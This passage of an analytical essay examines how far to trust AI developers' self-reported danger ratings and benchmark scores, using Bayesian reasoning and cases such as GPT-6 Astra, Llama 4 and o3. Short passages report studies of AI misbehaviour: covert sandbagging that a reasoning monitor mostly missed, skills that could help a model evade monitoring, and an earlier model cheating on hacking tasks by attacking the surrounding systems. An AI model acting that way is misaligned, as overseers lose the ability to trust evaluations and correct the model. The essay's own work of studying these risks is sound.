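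An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are hard to get by luck, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would manage that only about once in twenty tries. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy and are much weaker evidence of how it would do against other networks.

The Institute was struck that, to get in, the models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Institute pointed in particular to the rating's condition about novel attacks from start to finish.

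Several caveats weaken that support. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use, because the models ran with their cyber safeguards off. The network had automatic defenses but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the designers had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. This caveat matters most for the "Critical" rating, because a model that begins with a foothold hasn't shown that it can carry out the whole attack. The next version of the test will try the two starting points separately.

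Other limits suggest that the models could do better. The Institute expects that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Bayes' rule and a reluctant tester

Before December, even a reader who distrusted self-assessment had reason to give OpenAI's rating some weight. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio of how often the evidence appears when the claim is true to how often it appears when the claim is false.

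Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Among 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. A neutral tester raises an alarm for 70% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. That makes 140 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so an alarm raises the reader's estimate from 20% to about 78% (140 of 180). The tester clears the other 820 models, of which 60 are dangerous, so an all-clear lowers the estimate from 20% to about 7%.

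A developer that leans toward release wants more proof before it calls its own model dangerous. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the developer reports danger in only 30% of those and 2% of the safe ones. It raises 60 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so about 79% of its alarms are correct. It clears the other 924 models, but 140 of them are dangerous, so a cleared model still has about a 15% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the assessment.

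The developer's alarm is as strong evidence as the neutral tester's, because the developer's reluctance to raise alarms reduces false ones by about the same proportion as correct ones. Its all-clear is much weaker evidence, since the developer would have cleared most dangerous models too. A reader would need more than three independent all-clears from this developer to be as reassured as by one from the neutral tester, and all-clears from the same staff using the same methods are not independent.

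This works only if the tester's fault is reluctance to report danger. A careless tester who reports danger in 30% of 200 dangerous models and 20% of 800 safe ones raises 60 correct alarms and 160 false ones, so only 27% of the alarms are correct.

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision-maker who relies on an adviser to reduce complicated evidence to a simple recommendation can do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one. Someone who already favors an option will change course only on strong evidence, and an adviser who also favors that option can provide such evidence by recommending against it.

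A regulator might think a model has only a 5% chance of being dangerous and block it only if that chance passes 50%. The neutral tester's alarm would raise the chance to 42%, so the regulator would allow the release whatever the tester reported. A developer keen to release might report danger in only 30% of dangerous models and 0.2% of safe ones. Its alarm would raise the chance from 5% to 89%, so the regulator would block the model. But the regulator would still allow the release of the 70% of dangerous models that this developer fails to report.

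### Why ability is easier to prove than inability

Alarming results in tests of dangerous capabilities deserve more weight for a second reason, which applies even when the testers are neutral. Breaking out of a browser shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the testers did too little to elicit it. The main way a model could succeed without the skill is by having seen the answers, a problem OpenAI's second set of V8 flaws was meant to solve.

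A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which the model was told to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide it. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Nobody has reported that Astra does this unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

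This finding is a statement against interest, because it gives readers a reason to doubt the reassuring results in the same document, and OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from telling customers that its new flagship is harder to monitor. The Institute also tested Astra before launch and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring. For example, Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The Institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

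The system card also contains reassuring verdicts. OpenAI judged that Astra falls below "High" in AI self-improvement, its category for models that can speed up AI research, and below "Critical" in biology. The biology verdict rests on four tests, three of them new, and OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. These verdicts may be right, but they deserve less weight than the cyber rating, even though OpenAI published them all on the same day.

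OpenAI's decision to release Astra depended on another reassuring verdict, that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence includes tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into harmful cyber work, up from 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, a figure that does not include the effect of OpenAI's separate filters. Because the Institute switched the safeguards off, its December results confirm the danger but do not show whether the safeguards are adequate. For that, readers must rely on OpenAI's word and other outside tests.

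OpenAI has already had to qualify another of its reassuring results. It gave Astra very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, to see whether the model would repeat the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test relates to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

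### What the alarm cost OpenAI

The Bayesian argument assumes that a developer dislikes raising the alarm, and OpenAI's rating did have drawbacks for the company. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, and it warned that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company now monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". However, OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face attack, so the rating did not cause all of the lost time.

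Other facts suggest that the alarming rating hurt OpenAI less than it might appear. Astra went on sale two days after OpenAI announced the rating. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a skeptical blog post, notes that it shipped without the part that had earned it the rating. By then OpenAI had prepared its safeguards, so the rating no longer blocked the launch.

OpenAI was also selling the ability it had rated as dangerous. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company advertised the model as the state of the art in cybersecurity, among other things. In November it released a specialized model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a major leap in security research. Vetted customers can get the model through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for security professionals. A bank that wants a tool to find flaws in its own software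 may well see a "Critical" rating as a reason to buy.

OpenAI also gave up less by raising the alarm than it would have before the Hugging Face attack. Astra was not involved in the attack, but after it, few people would have believed OpenAI if the company had declared its strongest model harmless to computer networks.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic appears to have given up more than OpenAI, because it withheld a whole model and lost the income from general sales, while OpenAI withheld a set of abilities from most customers. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had discovered thousands of zero-days, some of them decades old. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the company promised not to release the model to the public and let technology vendors use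 it to find and fix flaws in their products through Project Glasswing.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview within days, and its findings were more measured. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that the Institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had a planted attack route and weak defenses, and the Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access.

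OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon gave outsiders a model to compare with Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the Institute's simulated attacks, and the Institute found the two models about level. OpenAI still released GPT-5.5, so two companies with models of similar ability made opposite decisions. At least part of Anthropic's alarm therefore reflected its caution or its marketing, as well as what the model could do, though the difference could equally mean that OpenAI was too relaxed.

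Anthropic gained from its restraint too. The announcement drew a lot of press attention, and Project Glasswing gave large companies that might later become paying customers access to the model. By September, Anthropic was selling the model's successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Critics who say that alarm sells

Critics have long accused AI companies of raising alarms that serve their own interests. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hype and of spreading fear. OpenAI published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

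In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new rivals. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. A month later, when Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model for espionage, LeCun called such studies dubious and said they were meant to get open models regulated out of existence.

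Dario Amodei answered Sacks by pointing to SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. The law's main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to crushing start-ups. Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply answers the charge about SB 53, but not about every rule Anthropic might want. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His example shows that some people who sound the alarm have no product to sell, but it is little evidence about the companies that do.

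The critics have interests too. When LeCun made his first accusation, he worked for a company that gave its models away, and rules against doing so would have hurt it. By the same reasoning that applies to OpenAI, his complaint about regulation deserves less weight than it would from someone with nothing at stake.

A better reply is that formal ratings differ from general warnings. An executive can warn about extinction in an interview without taking on any obligations, but a "Critical" rating triggers duties under the company's own framework, and failing to carry them out could cause trouble with regulators or customers. Formal ratings are therefore harder to use as advertising. The difference is smaller if the company has already met those duties when it announces the rating, as OpenAI believed it had.

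If raising alarm helps a developer sell its product or shape regulation, its alarms are weaker evidence of danger. Suppose it reports danger in 80% of dangerous models and 15% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, it would raise 160 correct alarms and 120 false ones, so an alarm would increase a reader's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to only about 57%.

| Tester | Reports danger in dangerous models | Reports danger in safe models | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
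|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Leans toward release | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Profits from alarm | 80% | 15% | 57% | 6% |

An all-clear from the alarmist developer is the most reassuring of the three, because that developer had a strong incentive to find danger and didn't. Readers therefore need to know which way a company leans before they adjust its reports, and the same company may lean toward alarm in one area and reassurance in another. OpenAI can sell a model's hacking skill to security teams, but it would have a harder time finding customers for a model that helps novices make biological weapons, so an alarm about biological weapons is more likely to be unwelcome to the company.

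Outside confirmation makes the company's motive much less important. Suppose the neutral tester also reports that the model is dangerous, and its mistakes are independent of the developer's. A reader who thought the developer profits from alarm goes from 57% to about 95% confidence that the model is dangerous, and one who thought it leans toward release goes from 79% to about 98%. The Institute's test likewise made the company's motive matter less in the argument about Astra, though the head start and the missing security team make it a weaker confirmation than the one in this example.

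Claims are also more credible when others can check them. OpenAI is reporting the two zero-days it found in V8 to V8's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws are real. A company would struggle to invent such a flaw, though it can still exaggerate how dangerous its model is in general.

### When silence is bad news

A developer with an unwelcome result can also say nothing. Two 1981 economics papers, Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explain why silence may not protect it. Both consider a seller who knows a product's quality and can keep quiet about it but cannot lie, because buyers can check claims or the law punishes false ones.

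Suppose everyone knows that each developer has tested its model and received a danger score from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. If the public assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 5.5, every developer with a score of 5 or less would publish it to look better. The silent ones would then have scores of 6 to 10, with an average of 8, so those with a 6 or a 7 would publish too. The average among the rest would rise to 9, so those with an 8 would publish, and then those with a 9. In the end only a developer with a 10 would have any reason to keep quiet, so the public could infer its score from its silence.

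The argument fails if the public doesn't know whether a developer ran the test. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed this for companies and their investors in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Managers with bad news can stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have no news.

In the example of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, suppose the test is perfect and developers publish only good results. If every developer runs the test, all 800 safe models get a published all-clear, so any model without one is certain to be dangerous. If only half run it, 400 safe models have no published result, and neither do the 200 dangerous ones, so a model without a result is dangerous only a third of the time. If one developer in ten runs it, the lack of a result raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to just 22%, and a developer that found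 its model dangerous looks almost the same as one that never ran the test.

The missing sycophancy score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant is mildly suspicious because readers know the test exists. Readers know less about what is missing for Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not list the tests it had chosen not to run. A developer may also have good reasons to withhold information, for instance if the details would help someone build a weapon.

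When outsiders can't tell which tests a developer has run, the developer also has less reason to test. If it fears a bad result, it can skip the test and truthfully say it has found nothing. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials, because companies could publish the successes and withhold the failures. Since 2005, the leading journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, so that outsiders can see when a result is missing. AI developers could likewise announce which tests they will run on a model before they run them.

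The Institute says it expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If it also announced which models it had asked to test and which companies had agreed, a developer's refusal would be the kind of silence that Milgrom and Grossman analyzed.

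## Llama 4 and o3: finding bias in published scores

One score can't show the direction or size of a developer's bias, but many scores can, especially if outsiders have measured the same thing. Most of the available data concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to advertise their models' capabilities. In April 2025, outsiders found that two famous benchmark scores, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, were far higher than the released models could achieve.

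### Meta's chat-tuned Llama 4

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a score for each model. A lead of 20 points means people prefer the higher-ranked model's answer about 53 times in 100.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised "an experimental chat version" that scored 1417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. The released version was a different model. LMArena added the released version to the site, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

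LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the contests behind the high score. In them, the experimental version gave longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, so style probably explains just part of its lead over the released version.

In its defense, Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions of its models and that the one it entered in the Arena was tuned for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the Arena's rules did not forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental". Meta did not say that the score gave readers no information about the model they could download. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please human voters. Willison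 records that LMArena then tightened its policies.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed reports about Llama 4 to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions. Testers can get things wrong in a model's first days. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis raised its index score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A". But hosting problems don't explain the Arena result, because LMArena confirmed that it had ranked two different models.

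In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving Meta, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms to found his own company, so he is not an ideal witness, but his account agrees with what LMArena found. Meta lost some credibility over the episode. When it published good scores for its next model, Muse Spark, Fortune (2026) reminded readers of Llama 4 and added that the results still had to hold up in tests by independent experts.

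### Choosing the best of many tries

A company can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result, which produces a flattering score without any tuning. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected contests from the Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image ranking. They attributed 10 on the main ranking to Google and one to the start-up Reka.

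Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, but each score has some random error because only a limited number of people voted. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, about two thirds of the scores will fall within 10 points of the true value. The highest score will, on average, be 20 points too high. The table shows how this excess depends on the number of variants and the size of the random error.

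| Variants tested | Average gain if luck has a standard deviation of 5 points | Of 10 points | Of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 31 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 45 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants, so capping each company at 10 would remove only about a quarter of the gain from testing 27.

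Ten points is a realistic figure. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. They also entered two candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is true, but a company that enters many variants benefits from that noise. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These can't both be right, since more variants must give a larger gain. LMArena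 pointed out that the result depends on how much the variants differ, which the simulation assumed. By LMArena's own estimate, a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, which fits the column for a standard deviation of 5.

LMArena also argued that the gain disappears as new people vote, because the winner's luck doesn't carry over. If a model's first 2,000 votes overstate its score by 20 points, another 2,000 will bring the error down to about 10. LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once.

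New votes don't remove the other advantage of testing many variants, which is that some really do please voters more. A company that picks its favorite from 27 may end up with the most flattering one, much as OpenAI did when it chose among versions of GPT-4o. New votes also don't help if the company advertises one model's score and releases a different model. LMArena says it publishes results only for publicly available models, but it had ranked Meta's experimental version, which nobody could download. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address the incentive to cherry-pick.

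Singh and colleagues have a stake in the dispute. Eight of the thirteen work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing Cohere's model less often than its rivals. They identified who made each variant by asking the models themselves, an approximate method, and they collected their data while Meta was preparing a launch. They did not see the private scores, so they can show that Meta could have chosen the best of 27 variants, but not that it did. The luck gained from such a choice couldn't have produced a drop from second place to 32nd, so most of that gap must come from the tuning.

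### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024, Mark Chen of OpenAI said in a livestream that every other available model scored below 2% on it, while o3 scored "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that o3 used a great deal of computing power to answer. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Two days later, Epoch reported that the released model had scored about 10%.

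Epoch offered several innocent explanations for the difference in scores, according to BusinessGhana. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power. It may also have tested o3 on a different set of problems, since the benchmark had 180 problems in November 2024 and 290 in the version Epoch used. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's result.

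The larger set of problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved at least 45. Suppose Epoch kept all 180 when it expanded the set and o3 failed all 110 new problems. o3 would still have solved 45 out of 290, or nearly 16%. So at least part of the difference must come from the model or the way it was run.

OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed. Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (2025) reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the released o3 was tuned for real-world use and speed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate set of reasoning puzzles, also said that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December. The released model did worse on those puzzles too, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, so the drop was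 not limited to Epoch's setup.

When Chen announced the score, few people knew that OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses this arrangement. OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions, except for those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for them.

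OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The released model's score is some evidence that OpenAI kept this agreement, because a model trained on the answers would probably have solved more than a tenth of the problems. But OpenAI could still have used the problems to decide what kind of mathematics to train its model on. Epoch's result also deserves extra weight because, like OpenAI's "Critical" rating, it went against its publisher's interests. Epoch had taken money from OpenAI and then published a number that embarrassed it.

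OpenAI handled this better than Meta did, because Chen said the score depended on heavy computing and OpenAI published the lower figure. But headlines reported the 25%, and customers who bought access in April got a weaker model.

Both scores came from FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch found errors in 42% of the test's problems and corrected or removed those problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score then went up, while the rankings stayed about the same. The errors had therefore lowered the scores of all the models, including those of the company that paid for the test.

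### Comparing pairs of scores

A single disputed score may have a special explanation. An outsider can check for a general bias by collecting every model that has both a company score and an independent score on the same test, and subtracting the independent score from the company's. Suppose there are 12 such models, the company's score is 3 points higher on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 4 ÷ √12, or about 1.2 points. The average gap is 2.6 times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce.

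*Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam and one of the most popular tests. Outsiders alone had scored 383 of the models and developers alone had scored 6, which leaves 12 with scores from both. In 11 cases, the same model received clearly different scores under different setups.

An independent score may be lower than the developer's because outsiders test the model less well, and this has to be ruled out before the gap is treated as evidence of bias. Outsiders may not know which settings suit the model, they have less computing power, and their software may reject correct answers, as Artificial Analysis's did with Scout. Most of these problems lower the score, so even an honest company will often report a higher score than independent testers do.

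One way to separate bias from skill is to check whether the company also scores its rivals' models higher than independent testers do. Suppose its score is 6 points above the independent one for its own model and 5 points above for other companies' models. Its setup raises scores for all the models, and only 1 point could be favoritism. If it instead scores its own model 6 points higher and its rivals' models no higher, the case for bias is much stronger.

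Few developers publish the data needed for this. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only 8 reran the competing models under one setup, 22 copied some of the competitors' scores from elsewhere, and 8 included any third-party evaluation. Two AI models from different companies classified the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. Some entries may therefore be wrong, though the first two models agreed well on these items.

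Scores copied from other reports can mislead even when no one intends it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) lists published results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the Multi-challenge test. NVIDIA gave it 58.29 in a report on one of its own models, while the test's owner gave it 45.34. NVIDIA had no reason to inflate a competing model's score, so the 13-point difference probably comes from different settings. It is almost as large as the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3.

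*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found that developers report most scores for the leading models themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. By then, most customers have already read the developer's figures.

### Tests that disappear

Developers can also make a model look better by dropping tests. An outsider can list every test in a company's report on one model, mark those missing from the report on the next, and look up independent results for the new model on all of them. Suppose a company reported 20 tests last time and drops 5. Outsiders find that the new model is worse than the old one on 7 of the 20, and that 4 of those 7 are among the 5 dropped. If the company had chosen the 5 at random, it would have dropped 4 or more of those 7 only about 3% of the time.

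This requires old reports, which are easy to find, and independent scores on the abandoned tests, which often aren't. A company may also drop a test for a good reason, because its models have mastered it or because it costs too much to run. If every company drops a test at about the same time, the test has probably become too easy, but it is more suspicious when a single company drops one just after a bad result.

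*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried something similar for the whole industry. It placed many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated each model's ability from two groups, 9 benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score and 10 that no leading developer reported. If companies trained their models to do well on the tests they advertise, or reported only the flattering ones, their models should look stronger on the first group. The study found no statistically significant sign of this.

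That is the best evidence that the two disputes of April 2025 were not typical, but it is limited. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a modest bias. A benchmark also counted as advertised even if only one company had ever published a score on it, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

### Results just on the right side of a line

Economists sometimes detect tax avoidance by plotting reported incomes and looking for a cluster just below the level where a higher rate begins. The same method can be used on test results wherever crossing a threshold has consequences. Suspicious results would cluster just above the best competitor's score on an advertised benchmark, and just below the safety framework's threshold on a danger test.

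Suppose 20 published results fall within five points of a threshold. If the threshold had no influence on them, about half should fall on each side, and the chance of 16 or more falling below it would be about 1 in 170.

The method needs many results measured against the same threshold, and AI has very few. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on a test of lying, just under the company's limit of 50%, but a single result can't show a pattern. Even a real cluster of scores just under a limit may not be a sign of bias. A developer that takes its threshold seriously might keep training a model until it lies less and release it as soon as it passes, which would also produce a score just under the limit. An outsider could check by giving the models a new test of the same trait. Only models that had really improved, rather than been adjusted to pass the old test, would do well on it. Nobody appears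 to have published such a study of AI safety thresholds.

### Changed settings

Besides the model, a percentage score depends on choices such as which problems count, how many attempts the model gets, how long it may think, what software it can use, and how the grader treats an answer in the wrong format. An outsider can record these choices for each release and check whether any of them changed at the same time as the score.

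Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. A model that solves a certain problem one time in ten will solve it at least once in eight tries 57% of the time, so a company that counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds can report a much higher score without improving the model. The gains eventually shrink. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times in 2025 and concluded that even 100 more attempts would not reveal many more problems the model could solve.

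The launch of GPT-6 Astra gave outsiders a rare view of scores changing in public. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published its announcement, withdrew it, and put it back about two hours later with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Some of the changes were large:

| Score | First version | Later that day | September 4 |
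|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought last-minute changes were normal because a model's settings are often still changing just before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more skeptical. They said a company can quickly rerun its tests under other conditions to get better marketing, and that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even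 the number of questions.

Outsiders can look for bias in the direction of a company's revisions. Honest corrections should help and hurt the new model about equally often, while a company that searches for better numbers will mostly find changes that help. Forlini gives figures for nine scores that OpenAI revised. Five of the revisions made Astra look better against the models on the page, and four made it look worse, because two Anthropic models gained on a medical test and Sol gained on two other tests. A five-to-four split is no evidence of bias, though OpenAI's reversals suggest that its checks before publication were poor. The count also gives a 0.2-point change in a coding score the same weight as a change of nearly 10 points in a competitor's score.

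Real corrections are the innocent cause of score changes that most often looks like manipulation. A reader who saw every FrontierMath score jump in June 2026 without knowing about the errors might have suspected that all the companies had loosened their settings at once. Chen proposes that companies state what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

### Rerunning the company's own test

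The most thorough check is to rerun the company's own test software. An outsider would first copy every setting to see whether the published score comes out. If it does, the company truthfully reported what it measured. To learn where the difference from the independent score came from, the outsider can then change one setting at a time, such as the time limit or the number of attempts, until the two scores match.

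OpenAI advertised that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The foundation measured 99.9% with especially powerful supporting software and 63% with the standard software. OpenAI's figure was accurate, but more than a third of it depended on the software around the model.

Rerunning a test can also reveal changes that the headline score doesn't show. The researcher Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter (2025) explains that OpenAI had altered the test in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other companies' models meaningless.

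Rerunning a test requires the test software, the exact version of the model, and enough computing power. Companies and testers rarely supply all the details. Of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results in the collection, only 104 included the minimum information needed to repeat them. Epoch AI does better with FrontierMath, publishing its code, prompt, and limit on how much text the model may process, although most of the problems have to stay secret.

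A company may have reported its score honestly even if a rerun doesn't match it. It may have updated the model since the announcement, as OpenAI did with o3. Models also answer differently from one run to the next, and the host of an open model may have set it up badly, as Al-Dahle said had happened with Llama 4. Several reruns on different hosts would show how much run-to-run variation and setup affect the score.

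### Boasts err upward and reassurances downward

None of this shows that Meta or OpenAI understated the dangers of their models. Developers want high scores on advertised benchmarks but low scores on dangerous-capability tests. A company that exaggerates its model's mathematical ability has shown that it will choose convenient numbers, so readers may reasonably trust it a little less. But it has made its model look more capable, whereas an error that hid a danger would make the model look less capable. Different teams may also run the two kinds of test.

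Settings that make an advertisement misleading are often the right ones for a test for dangerous abilities. In April 2025, a customer choosing a model needed to know that the released o3 scored 10%, while someone judging what the technology could do with a large budget needed the 25%. OpenAI said it might restore Sol's lower ExploitBench score of 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level it did not sell. That would be fair to customers, but 11.5% is the better number for assessing risk, since the model had the ability whether or not OpenAI sold that setting.

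Outsiders can use the same methods on danger tests by looking for scores that are too low instead of too high. If a developer tested 27 equally capable versions of a model and reported only the lowest score, it would understate the danger by 20 points, as much as reporting only the highest would overstate it. In pairs of company and outside scores, a lower danger score from the company would be the warning sign.

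A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is harder to excuse when the outsider's is higher. An outsider's mistakes usually lower a score, so they can explain why Epoch measured a lower score than OpenAI did, but not why METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same Claude model on AI research tasks. Differences in the setup might explain that result.

No one appears to have systematically compared companies' danger scores with outsiders' scores. Developers keep many of the tests secret, and outsiders seldom get a model without its safeguards. Outsiders can sometimes compare a company's old reassurances with facts that emerge later. They can also compare a model's launch announcement with its safety assessment, since the two often measure similar skills. If a company gives its model the maximum thinking time on the coding tests in the announcement and less on the hacking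 tests in the system card, it should have to explain why.

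## Anthropic's reports on AI-accelerated research: an outsider reads the same evidence

When an outsider and a developer get different scores, they have usually run different tests, so we can learn little from the gap about anyone's judgment. Anthropic and METR came closer to a controlled comparison in 2026. In its February and August risk reports, Anthropic judged how much AI was speeding up its own research, and each time METR then read much of the same internal evidence and reached its own verdict. In November, METR also published an estimate of the speed-up.

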